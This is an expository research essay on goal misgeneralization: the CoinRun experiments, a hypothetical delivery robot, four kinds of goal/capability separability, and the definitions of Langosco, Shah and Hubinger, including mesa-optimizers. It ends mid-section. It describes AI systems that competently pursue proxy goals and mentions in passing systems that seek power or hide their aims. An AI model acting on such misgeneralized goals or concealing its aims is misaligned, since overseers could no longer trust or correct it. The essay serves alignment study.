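# What goal misgeneralization arguments require of the separation between goals and capabilities

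## What could it mean for a network's goals and capabilities to be separable?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system still acts competently in a new kind of situation but pursues something its designers did not intend. The feedback in training was correct, but some other target happened to earn the same reward, and the system learned to pursue that one. Taken literally, the name describes a network that has a goal and a set of capabilities, and whose goal can go wrong while its capabilities stay sound. It is unclear whether trained networks are built like that, and how much depends on it.

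The first demonstration, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), used a neural network trained to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The player starts at the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, the game returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Collecting the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. Such training produces a policy, a rule that takes what the player currently sees, here the pixels on the screen, and gives the next action. Training ran for 200 million time steps over 100,000 levels, and in every level the coin was at the far right, beside a wall.

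The experimenters then tested the agent in levels where they had moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent ran and jumped to the right-hand end as capably as before, but it usually went past the coin without collecting it.

The coin still had some influence on the agent. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy would hit an invisible coin by accident, and their agent hit the real coin more often than that. "It learned to go right" is therefore a fair summary of the behaviour but not an exact one. They also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result, and more randomization helped further. Going right and going to the coin still earned the same reward in the other 98%, so a small share of levels where the two differed was enough to shift what the agent pursued.

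The experiment is four years old and tiny by current standards, but it remains the standard example. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain the term to governments.

### A robot and a red door

Suppose designers train a delivery robot in several buildings and reward it for leaving each parcel at the door whose number matches the label. By chance, the matching door is red in every building. The intended goal is to deliver to the matching door. "Go to the red door" is a proxy goal, a different task that earned the same reward during training. The robot then works in a building where the matching door is blue and another door is red. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets.

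If the robot takes the lift, steers round people and leaves the parcel with the dentist, that is goal misgeneralization. If the new lighting upsets its camera and it drives into a wall, that is capability misgeneralization: it has stopped acting competently. (Had the designers rewarded red doors by mistake, the fault would lie in the reward, and people in the field would speak of misspecification instead.)

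Real systems show both failures. In slides on the CoinRun work, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a contrast change that corrupts the agent's image input and causes a capability failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, which it could find during training by following an expert. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the anti-expert through a landscape full of obstacles and accumulated negative reward, even though past reward was one of its inputs.

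The idea that goals and capabilities are separate parts of a network comes from the structure of a reinforcement-learning problem, which has two parts: the dynamics, which determine what happens after each action, and the reward. Langosco and colleagues use this division when they roughly match capabilities to understanding the dynamics and goals to understanding the reward. The policy, though, is a single function from observations to actions. Training with the same dynamics but a different reward will yield a different function, but this doesn't imply that either function has a part that represents the reward.

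The definitions of goal misgeneralization may require a different kind of separation than the arguments that systems with misgeneralized goals are dangerous, which describe, for example, a system that seeks power or hides its aims. The definitions might apply to a system on a weak reading of "separable" while an argument for danger depends on a stronger one.

### Four kinds of separation

*Behavioural separability* means that competence and target vary independently in what the robot does, whatever is inside it. To test for it, an experimenter puts the red door on the third floor and the matching door on the first, starts the robot from many places, and records which door it reaches and how direct its route is. If the robot takes short routes to the red door from every starting place, it has kept its competence but has the wrong target. Conversely, a robot with a worn wheel that takes twice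 as long but still reaches the dentist's has lost competence and kept its target.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a follow-up study of failures like CoinRun's, uses a check like this. It reports scores on "distinguishing levels", where the true goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. It also reports a proxy score, which was not used in training, to rule out incapacity as the cause of low reward. In one game, where a mouse collects keys to open chests, the proxy was hard to define, so the researchers counted the keys the mouse carried. No distinguishing level had more than three chests within reach, so a mouse with more than three keys was probably collecting keys for their own sake.

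*Separability across models* holds if training could have produced two networks with the same competence and different targets, even if neither has a distinct goal part. Shah and colleagues describe the general situation, in which two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance. To test the robot for this kind of separability, one could train it a hundred times, changing only the random seed, and look for two equally quick robots, one of which goes to red doors and the other to matching numbers.

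In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) measured competence and preference separately in a small maze. They trained 100 agents, differing only in random seed, to reach a yellow line. They then tested each agent on 1,000 levels that offered a choice between objects, such as a green line and a yellow gem. They measured competence by episode length (about 4 steps for a trained agent, 96 for a random one) and preference by how often an agent took one object before the other. When the choice was between the green line and the yellow gem, most agents stayed capable. Many of these preferred the line, and others preferred the gem.

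The likely explanation is that the agents had learned to detect the line through different colour channels. Yellow in a digital image is red plus green. Agents that used the green channel seem to have gone for the green line, and those that used the red channel for the gem. The behaviour fits either a difference in goals or a difference in perception, and separability across models does not require choosing between these descriptions.

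*Representational separability* means that the robot has an internal state that encodes its target, distinct from the states that encode its knowledge and skills. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small model trained to extract a piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. An experimenter would collect activations before the robot sets off, in buildings where the red door, the matching door and the nearest door are all in different places, and train a probe to predict which door the robot will head for.

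Finding "red door, third floor" in the robot's activations would not be enough to show that reaching the door is its goal. The camera image already contains the red door, so almost any vision network will carry its position somewhere. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) addresses a similar worry about "world models", internal models of the surroundings, by adding conditions to check that the supposed model is not a trivial consequence of the network's data or task. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that believing an outcome has occurred and having it as a goal are very different states with the same content. So the robot might represent the red door only as part of its map, without having it as a goal.

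Psychologists have an old method for telling goals from habits, which *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) calls reward devaluation. The experimenter moves the water in a maze, and if the rat stops going to the old spot after minimal training, researchers take this as evidence of a represented goal, since goals combine flexibly with new knowledge and habits do not. One could test the robot in a similar way by updating its map to show the red door at the west end of the building instead of the east, then starting it in a corridor with no door in view. If the robot turns west at once, it has combined the new fact with something that picks out red doors, whereas if it goes east, it was acting from habit. This is still behavioural evidence, so it supports a claim about the robot's internal states but doesn't show where in the network the goal is represented.

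Goals and capabilities are *causally separable* if changing whatever fixes the target redirects the system without reducing its competence, and damaging the competence doesn't change the target. We can test this by intervening on the network. One common method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. Suppose the robot is heading for a red door, and we copy in activations from a run in which it headed for a blue one. If the two are separable, the robot should turn for the blue door and still avoid the people in the corridor it is actually in.

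That last condition is easy to fail, as Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, which studied robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. In four of five designs, editing the part that processes images and language restored the choice of task when the instruction was missing. Random edits of the same size and edits for the wrong task did not. These edits seem to set a goal from outside. In a test on a physical arm, they instead copied over the activity of the part that generates movements, then moved the target object by 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on empty air if nothing was there. The copying had directed the arm to a set of coordinates without preserving its ability to find the object.

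### Which kinds bring others with them

A system can be behaviourally separable and have no goal state at all. For example, a lookup table could control the robot on a floor of 20 by 20 squares. Each row would list the positions of the robot, the red door and the matching door, and give one move. With all three on different squares, the table would have 400 × 399 × 398 rows, or about 63.5 million. If every row gave the first step of a shortest path to the red door, the robot would reach that door from anywhere, wherever the door was, and ignore the matching one. A second table could give steps to the matching door instead. The two tables would be equally competent with different targets, so they would also be separable across models.

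Every row of the red-door table lists both the red door and the matching door, so no single row's list of doors shows which one is the goal. The goal appears only in the pattern of moves across millions of rows, and no state encodes it. Redirecting the robot would therefore require rewriting almost every row. Swapping the two door positions in the input would also send the robot to the matching door, but that amounts to giving it the wrong position for the red door. An experimenter who edits a real network and sees its behavior change must likewise rule out that the edit changed the network's information about its surroundings and left its goal intact.

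A table for raw camera images would be impossibly large, so nobody should take this as a guess about how the CoinRun agent works. It settles only what behaviour can establish by logic alone. (Policies in table form, under the name of "devices", also serve as the contrast to goal-directed agents in the formal definition that Langosco and colleagues give.)

Behaviour can reveal more about an agent's knowledge than about its goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* that a model of the environment can be extracted from the policy of a sufficiently general agent, and that better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. But their method takes the goal as an input, along with the policy, so the result leaves open whether the agent encodes a goal.

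Separability across models nearly implies the behavioural kind. If two equally competent robots have different targets in the new building, they cannot both have the intended one, so at least one is competently pursuing something else. Behavioural separability less reliably implies separability across models. A robot may head capably for red doors even if the same training could not have produced one that heads for matching numbers, perhaps because its camera cannot resolve the digits. Causal separability roughly implies both other kinds, because the robots before and after the edit are equally competent but have different targets. The implication is only rough because an edit may make a network that no training run would have reached.

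Being able to read a goal in a network's internal states doesn't establish that the network steers by it, and the reverse inference isn't safe either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that an accurate probe may have detected something merely correlated with the property of interest, and that later layers may never use the information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what "representation" means across several sciences, also allows that an internal state can hold information that matters for the system's goals, in an easily decoded format, and still play no part in what the system does. The robot policies of Grant and colleagues come close to this. A probe could tell with over 99% accuracy which kind of prompt the policy had received, yet the prompt made little difference to behaviour when the scene itself showed what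 to do.

The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies one model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it navigates grid mazes to a goal square. A probe found the goal square between 83% and 99% of the time, depending on the size of the grid, though it tended to mark neighbouring squares as well. Patching a single layer at the probed positions had no effect on the model's choice of action. Patching every layer at once did change it, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the action. These preliminary experiments don't establish whether the information about the goal is unused where the probe finds it or is spread so widely that a local edit cannot shift it.

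A network can also use information that a probe recovers poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts objects. When they copied the middle-layer activations for one object in a two-object picture into the run on a one-object picture, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2, even though a probe recovered the count only poorly from such activations. In the final layers, the probe scored above 90%, but copying had no effect. A count is not a goal, but in both cases a probe's success or failure does not by itself show whether the network uses the state being probed.

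Some philosophers define representation in a way that closes part of this gap. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts criteria from the philosopher Harding, on which activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations could misrepresent it. On this stricter definition, a represented target does drive behaviour, but this doesn't show that goals and capabilities are causally separable. The state that picks out the red door might also help the robot keep its bearings. In that case, any edit strong enough to turn the robot away from the dentist would also leave it lost in the corridor.

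## What do the published definitions require?

Two papers from 2022 established the term "goal misgeneralization" but defined it differently. Neither definition requires a network to contain a goal, though one includes a condition on how easily the network could be changed, which amounts to a weak causal claim. A 2019 definition concerns internal structure and is more demanding than either.

### Agents and devices

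Langosco and colleagues informally say that an agent misgeneralizes its goal when it gets low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function, which they call the behavioural objective. The phrase "appears to optimize" is the difficult part of this definition. Even a robot that keeps driving into a wall scores perfectly on a reward function that rewards driving into that wall, so the definition needs a way to exclude such cases.

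Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had already proposed a method for this in *Agents and Devices*. One can describe a system as a device, by giving its output for each input, or as an agent, by naming the function it optimizes. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The method works out which description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

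The calculation starts from a trajectory, the record of what a policy observed and did in one run. For the agent description, one lists the possible reward functions R and gives each a prior, which is its probability before anyone has seen the behaviour. One then works out a likelihood for each, which is how probable the trajectory would be if the system were pursuing that reward function. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and adding up the results gives the agent mixture:

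p_agent(trajectory) = sum over all R of prior(R) × p(trajectory | R)

The device mixture has the same form, with possible policies d in place of reward functions:

p_device(trajectory) = sum over all d of prior(d) × p(trajectory | d)

The likelihood for a device is the probability that policy d produces the trajectory when it runs in the environment. The likelihood for an agent requires an assumption about how a system behaves when it pursues R imperfectly. Langosco and colleagues mention a popular choice, in which a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Another option is to train a network on R and use the probability that it produces the trajectory, but this requires too much computation. In their own test, they assumed that the agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and errs otherwise, and they averaged over every ε from 0 to 1.

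Under Definition 2.1 of "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning", a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is greater than p_device on average over the trajectories it produces there.

A goal can be the better description of behavior, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the delivery robot crosses a floor of 20 by 20 squares to the red door in 20 moves, never visiting a square twice, and each move is the only best one of the four available for reaching that door. If all 400 squares are equally likely goals, the red door's square has a prior of 1/400. Averaging (1 − ε)^20 over all values of ε gives a likelihood of 1/21, so the agent mixture is at least 1 in 8,400. The devices are all the tables that list one fixed move for each square, with equal priors. Each square the robot visits rules out three quarters of the remaining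 tables, so the device mixture is 1/4^20, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. The agent mixture is larger because a single goal predicts all 20 moves, whereas a table needs a separate entry for each.

### Testing the definition on a grid

Langosco and colleagues tried out the definition on a grid of the same size. They wrote rules, rather than training networks, to generate four kinds of trajectory from random starting squares. In the normal case, the policy takes the shortest path to a fixed square, where the goal is. In the goal misgeneralization case, the goal has moved to a random square, but the policy still takes the shortest path to the fixed square. In the capability failure case, the policy can follow only one route, from the usual start to the usual goal. When it starts elsewhere, it moves at random for up to 50 steps, and if it reaches that route, it follows it to the end. In the robust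 case, the policy takes the shortest path to the goal wherever the goal is.

| Policy | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Odds of agent to device, from these figures | Reported probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal case | 5.7 | 20.8 | 3.6 million to 1 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 1 to 20 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 485 million to 1 | 0.9999 |

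The figures in the first two columns are negative natural logarithms, so a smaller number means a more probable trajectory. For the misgeneralizing policy, p_agent is e^−14.1, about 7.5 in ten million, and p_device is e^−30, about 9 in a hundred trillion. If agent and device are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | trajectory) = p_agent / (p_agent + p_device) = 1 / (1 + e^(14.1 − 30)) ≈ 0.9999999

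For the capability failure, the same formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(72 − 69)), or about 0.047, which is lower than the reported 0.0674. Rounding could explain the difference. If 72 and 69 are rounded to the nearest whole number, the true gap could be from 2 to 4, and the probability from 0.018 to 0.119. A gap of 2.63 would give the reported figure.

In the first two rows, the same policy goes to the same square by the same kind of path, and only the location of the goal differs. So the comparison of mixtures shows that the policy is pursuing something, but not whether it is the right goal. The low-reward condition shows that it is not what the designers wanted.

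The capability failure is classified as a device by a small margin, but neither mixture predicts its moves much better than chance. A walk of 50 moves in random directions has a probability of 1/4^50, whose negative logarithm is 69.3, and both mixtures give figures close to that. Orseau and colleagues found the same for a random walk of 100 steps, with 141.64 for the device and 144.11 for the agent. The gap was much wider when their simulated system turned whenever it met a wall, with 20.09 for the device and 45.55 for the agent. Definition 2.1 therefore excludes some quite orderly behaviour as well as chaotic behaviour. A policy that gets round a maze by following walls might look competent and earn low reward without having a misgeneralized goal.

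The definition doesn't require much efficiency. One of Orseau and colleagues' trajectories took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon that was 36 steps away, and it was still classified as an agent, scoring 72.04 as an agent and 83.53 as a device (lower is better). Changing targets affects the classification more. A system that headed for one balloon and then switched to another scored 92.14 as an agent with a single goal, 64.49 as a device, and 30.30 as an agent allowed to switch goals. Langosco and colleagues left switching out of their version, so a policy that competently changed its target halfway could fail their test.

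The result also depends on which devices one includes. In the gridworld test, a device could respond only to the kind of square directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal). The misgeneralizing policy could be written as a table with one move for each position, but the test did not include such tables among its devices. If the devices include every possible computer program, some of them will take a goal and act on it. The device description can then be worse than the agent description by at most a fixed amount, the length of such a program's description. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is relative to the observer and call it a subjective probability.

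The calculation does not refer to the inside of the system. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network can play at a high level by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. They still think it is natural to describe the network in terms of goals, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. The previous section's robot, which is controlled by a lookup table, would qualify for the same reason.

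In practice, researchers rarely calculate the mixtures. Langosco and colleagues concede that it is hard to define a useful prior over objectives and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. They did not do the calculation for CoinRun, where showing that a plausible proxy existed was enough for their purposes. It isn't obvious what the result would have been, since "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" is also a short description of a device. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* relies on scores instead. It reports true and proxy scores, and it checks that the policy is still capable by measuring performance on levels where the two goals agree.

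### Capabilities as tasks a model could quickly learn

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would apply to any learning system, including those without a reward function. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording the prompt (the text given to a language model) or fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of data). They call the model's behaviour *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well in that setting, without tuning. A goal consistent with the model's behaviour in training is a train goal, and one consistent with its behaviour in the test setting is a test goal.

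Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. Shah and colleagues state that the model need not have an internal representation of a goal, or a "desire" to pursue one.

Under these definitions, a goal is a kind of capability. Shah and colleagues say that consistent goals are exactly those capabilities that a model exhibits without any tuning. The definitions therefore distinguish what a model pursues from what it could do by how much tuning each task needs. They don't require any part of the network to correspond to either.

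Their simplest example is an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a user, Alice. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of three features (cost, number of stops, and whether the flight is at night) and picks the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three features, and stops most of all. In the first training example, she chooses a nonstop night flight that costs 7 over two one-stop flights, a night flight that costs 4 and a day flight that costs 8. Her weights give these flights scores of −10, −12 and −13.

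Now suppose the assistant learns the weights 1, −5 and 2, so that it favours expensive flights at night. It gives the same three flights scores of 9, 1 and 3, and makes the same choice as Alice. The second training example doesn't distinguish the two sets of weights either, because Alice again pays more to avoid a stop. Both sets are train goals, but in the test setting, where the choices differ, the assistant picks the flight that Alice would like least.

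*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge sharply elsewhere, a training process that may return any "robustly capable" agent can return one that misgeneralizes.

What the flight assistant is capable of depends on what counts as quick tuning, which Shah and colleagues call "a thorny question". They assume that tuning can change the three weights directly. The assistant is then capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because setting the weights to 1, 0 and 0 makes it do so, but it is not capable of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because none of its features records that. In this example, the goal (the weights) is cleanly separated from the rest of the system. The definition does not require this separation, and a neural network usually has no short list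 of meaningful numbers to change.

Shah and colleagues' definition, unlike Langosco and colleagues', requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Suppose the delivery robot goes to red doors because its camera is too poor to read door numbers. Its reward is low and its routes are direct, so it meets Langosco and colleagues' Definition 2.1. But quick tuning would not get it to the matching door, so under Shah and colleagues' definition this is a capability failure.

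The definition also covers systems that do not act in an environment. Shah and colleagues include a classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies. All its training pictures of wolves contained snow, and it learned to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow. They suggest that one can interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, and say that goal failures and capability failures are hard to tell apart in this kind of learning.

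### Does the tuning condition require causal separability?

Shah and colleagues offer their account of capability as provisional, and they don't discuss what it implies about a network's structure. But it seems to imply that if a model misgeneralizes in their sense, a small change to its prompt or parameters would make it apply its competence to the intended task. This is a causal claim because it concerns the result of an intervention.

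The definition requires only a weak separation, which falls short of full causal separability in three ways. First, the change to the model need not act on anything that encodes its target, since fine-tuning can adjust all of a network's parameters slightly and the definition applies whichever of them matter. Second, the model may lose other skills, provided that it ends up doing the intended task well. Third, the definition does not settle whether damaging the model's competence would leave its target unchanged.

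The condition still excludes the lookup table from the previous section. Redirecting the table would mean rewriting almost all of its rows, which is hardly quicker than writing a new one. By that standard, the table is not capable of delivering to the matching door, so its goal has not misgeneralized. A neural network that made the same moves but could be redirected with only a little fine-tuning would be a case of goal misgeneralization. Two systems that behave identically before any tuning can therefore be classified differently under this definition, but not under Definition 2.1.

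This conclusion about the table depends on which kind of tuning one allows. Swapping the two door positions in the input would also redirect the robot. If that change counts as prompting, the table was already capable of the task.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, and treat the prompt as a background condition, like the lighting in a room where someone is examining a vase. On this view, prompting doesn't change the model. If a prompt gets it to do the intended task, the same network can pursue either target, depending partly on the input. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so it produces a different model. If fine-tuning succeeds, this shows only that a network close to the original would do the intended task. This is a form of separability across models, with the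 added claim that the two models are near each other.

One of Shah and colleagues' examples involves no fine-tuning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples in which it asks a user for the values of two unknown numbers and then evaluates an expression. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The misgeneralized goal was to ask at least one question. Here the prompt serves as the training data, so the natural way to tune the model would be to add an example with no unknowns. If this worked, it would show that different training data yields a different target, but it would tell us little about whether Gopher has a separate internal state for its goal.

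Both kinds of tuning can also supply a competence that the model lacked. Harding and Sharadin imagine telling a model to answer 57 to any question and then asking it for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without doing any addition. They therefore count only outputs that are best explained as directed at the task. An experimenter can test for this by changing 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and "+" to "plus", which should not. They say a model has a capability if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is directed at the task. This definition suits a misgeneralizing model, because its failures at the intended task are poor evidence of inability if it was doing something else. But the definition also requires some account of what a model's output is directed at before one can say what the model is capable of. Harding and Sharadin accept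 that behaviour may not settle what the output is directed at, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

The worry with fine-tuning is that it may teach the model a task instead of revealing that the model could already do it. Shah and colleagues took their account of capability from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a paper about Codex, a language model that writes programs. That paper's definition requires a technique that draws on capabilities "latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". This excludes teaching, but the definition is circular, because applying it requires already knowing which capabilities are latent. Shah and colleagues avoid this circularity by comparing fine-tuning with learning from scratch. Their comparison is rather lenient, since a large network that has learned a great deal about language will learn most new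 language tasks faster than an untrained one. They set no threshold for how much faster it has to be.

The Codex paper also classes a model as misaligned only if it can distinguish situations in which the user wants one output from those in which the user wants another. In the experiment, Codex wrote worse code for a new problem after seeing three example solutions with subtle bugs than after seeing correct ones, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers inferred from the results with correct examples that Codex could write better code, and they assumed that fine-tuning it to detect the instruction would be easy. Shah and colleagues dropped the condition that a model can tell what the user wants, so under their definition the red-door robot can misgeneralize even if it has no way of telling that anyone cares about the numbers.

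Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can redirect a model without removing its earlier capabilities. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning may add a "wrapper" around an existing capability. When the researchers removed the wrapper, or trained the model to forget it, the model did well on its original task again. In such a case, an intervention can separate the change in behaviour from the underlying skill, but this does not show whether the wrapper is anything like a goal.

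Researchers have also tried to measure how much tuning a capability needs. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) uses soft prompts, which are strings of numbers fed to the model in place of words. An algorithm optimizes these numbers with the same mathematics as training, but the model's parameters stay fixed, as in ordinary prompting. This helps because a model may have a capability that hand-written prompts fail to elicit. However, a sufficiently optimized prompt might supply part of the capability itself, which is also a worry with fine-tuning. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists two open questions: what the right concept of a capability is, and how to tell a capability that a model lacks from one that it has but did not use.

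### A definition based on internal structure

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by what happens inside the system. An optimizer searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the optimizing and the cap doesn't search for anything. Similarly, training may optimize a network for a task without making the network an optimizer. If training does produce a network that searches in this way, the network is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective.

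Hubinger and colleagues give an example similar to the delivery robot, in which an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors, a mesa-optimizer whose objective was to reach something red would navigate competently to other red objects. They call such a system pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the designers' on the training data but not robustly elsewhere. They say the system's capabilities might generalize while its objective does not, which is nearly the same wording that people later used for goal misgeneralization.

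A mesa-objective has to be in the system and guide its search. This definition requires representational separability, since the objective is distinct from the search process and from whatever the system knows about the consequences of its plans. A behavioural objective, by contrast, is what an observer would infer from perfect information about the system's behaviour. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, which is to do whatever the brick does, so we learn very little from knowing that a system has one.

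The definition also gives some reason to expect causal separability, but doesn't guarantee it. If someone reversed the scores in a chess program that searches for winning positions, it would search for losing ones instead. But if the program had also learned which moves are worth considering, and had learned this only from playing to win, it might never consider the best losing moves and so be rather bad at losing. Training shapes the search and the objective together, so an explicit objective may still be hard to replace without loss of skill. Hubinger and colleagues say that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm, and their definition doesn't imply that the goal is a module or a smaller agent inside the network.

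Shah and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues, both writing in 2022, reject the idea that goal misgeneralization requires a mesa-optimizer. Shah and colleagues treat mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization and say that other types can occur without explicit search. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, but that the two concepts may be equivalent under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization.

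### Objectives or generalization?

By 2021, alignment researchers framed the problem behind these definitions in two ways. In the objective-focused framing, which grew out of Hubinger and colleagues' work, the danger is that a capable model will search for ways to achieve an explicit objective that differs from the one its designers trained it on. Researchers then need a training objective that rewards good behaviour in every situation, and a model whose own objective matches it. In the generalization-focused framing, the danger is that a model in a new situation will competently take high-impact actions that are not aimed at what people want, whatever mechanism produces them. Researchers then need to get the right behaviour in training and make sure that the model never behaves catastrophically on any other input.

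Rohin Shah, who later led the work on the tuning definition, strongly preferred the generalization-focused framing. Shah doubted that real systems would have mesa-objectives in the usual strict sense, such as a simple function that the system maximizes, and thought researchers needed concepts that apply to the systems people actually build. A mesa-objective also has to apply to every input, whereas researchers can limit the demand for acceptable behaviour to inputs that are reasonably likely to occur, which is more practical if nobody expects to understand a large network completely. Shah was happy to say that a model behaves acceptably if it is trying to do what people want, but objected to assuming that "trying" must mean maximizing a stored function.

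Another argument for this framing concerns behavioural objectives. If one infers a model's objective from everything it would ever do, with no allowance for mistakes, the model is always perfectly competent at that objective, so every failure is a failure of goals. Allowing for mistakes requires distinguishing them from unusual preferences, and it is unclear how to do that. Supporters of the generalization-focused framing therefore treat goal failures and capability failures as ends of a spectrum, with no sharp boundary unless one knows how the model implements its objective.

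The objective-focused framing is more useful if networks learn to plan towards internally represented goals, because researchers who found such a goal could reason about what the network would do in untested situations. The framing's supporters also expected the worst catastrophes to come from misaligned objectives rather than from habits that generalize badly. Some researchers wanted a position in between. They argued that humans have intentions without a single explicit objective, and that AI systems might likewise have several competing heuristics that together determine what they do.

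The table below sets the three definitions against the four kinds of separability.

| Definition | Behavioural | Across models | Representational | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues: low reward, and an agent describes the behaviour better than a device does | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Shah and colleagues: does another task well, and could quickly learn the intended one | Required | Assumed in their general framework, where two parameter settings both fit the training data | Not required | Weak form required: a small change to the prompt or parameters would produce the intended behaviour |
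| Hubinger and colleagues: searches according to an explicit objective that matches the intended one only in training | Expected in new situations, but not part of the criterion | Not required | Required | Made more likely by the explicit objective, but not guaranteed |

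## Can behaviour alone tell a wrong goal from a missing capability?

Both 2022 definitions require that an observer can tell from behaviour whether a system has the wrong goal or lacks the skill to reach the right one. Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, sketched this distinction in a short note, *2-D Robustness* (2019). He proposed two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", for robustness, which engineers usually treat as a single measure of how well a system keeps working after a distribution shift. A system that breaks in a new situation is low on the capability axis, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal is high on capability and low on alignment. On this view, more robustness is not always better, because people might prefer some systems to become totally confused in new situations rather than stay competent with the wrong objective.

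Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes. With a single axis, one can compare the system's performance on the designers' objective before and after the shift, but this doesn't show how much of any loss belongs to each axis. A reader of the note suggested measuring capability on its own by inferring a reward function from what the system does in the new situation, training a fresh system until it does equally well by that function, and counting the training steps. This method depends on inferring the reward function, which is the hard part.

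### Several descriptions of one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. It usually assumes that the agent acts optimally, or optimally apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They were interested in human preferences, but their mathematics applies to any policy.

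Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair. The reward function R gives a number for each action in each situation, and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and errors. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. They also assume that the observer already knows how the environment works and what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

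Suppose a simplified version of CoinRun has five squares in a row, a wall at the right-hand end, and a coin above the third square. The agent can move left, move right or jump, and a jump from the third square collects the coin. The trained agent moves right on every square and then keeps pushing against the wall. At least four combinations of a goal and a set of capabilities fit this policy.

| Planner and reward | Reward under the coin for left, right, jump | How the planner chooses | Why the agent misses the coin |
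|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner, "go right" reward | 0, 1, 0 | Takes the highest reward | Wrong goal |
| Perverse planner, opposite reward | 0, −1, 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Wrong goal and the worst possible planning |
| Fixed rule, no reward | 0, 0, 0 | Moves right whatever the reward | No goal |
| Faulty planner, coin reward | 0, 0, 1 | Heads for the coin but mistakes the wall for it | Right goal, missing capability |

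Any policy can be described as the perfect planner, the perverse planner or the fixed rule. The perfect planner's reward function assigns 1 to whatever the policy would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. Reversing the signs gives the perverse planner's reward function.

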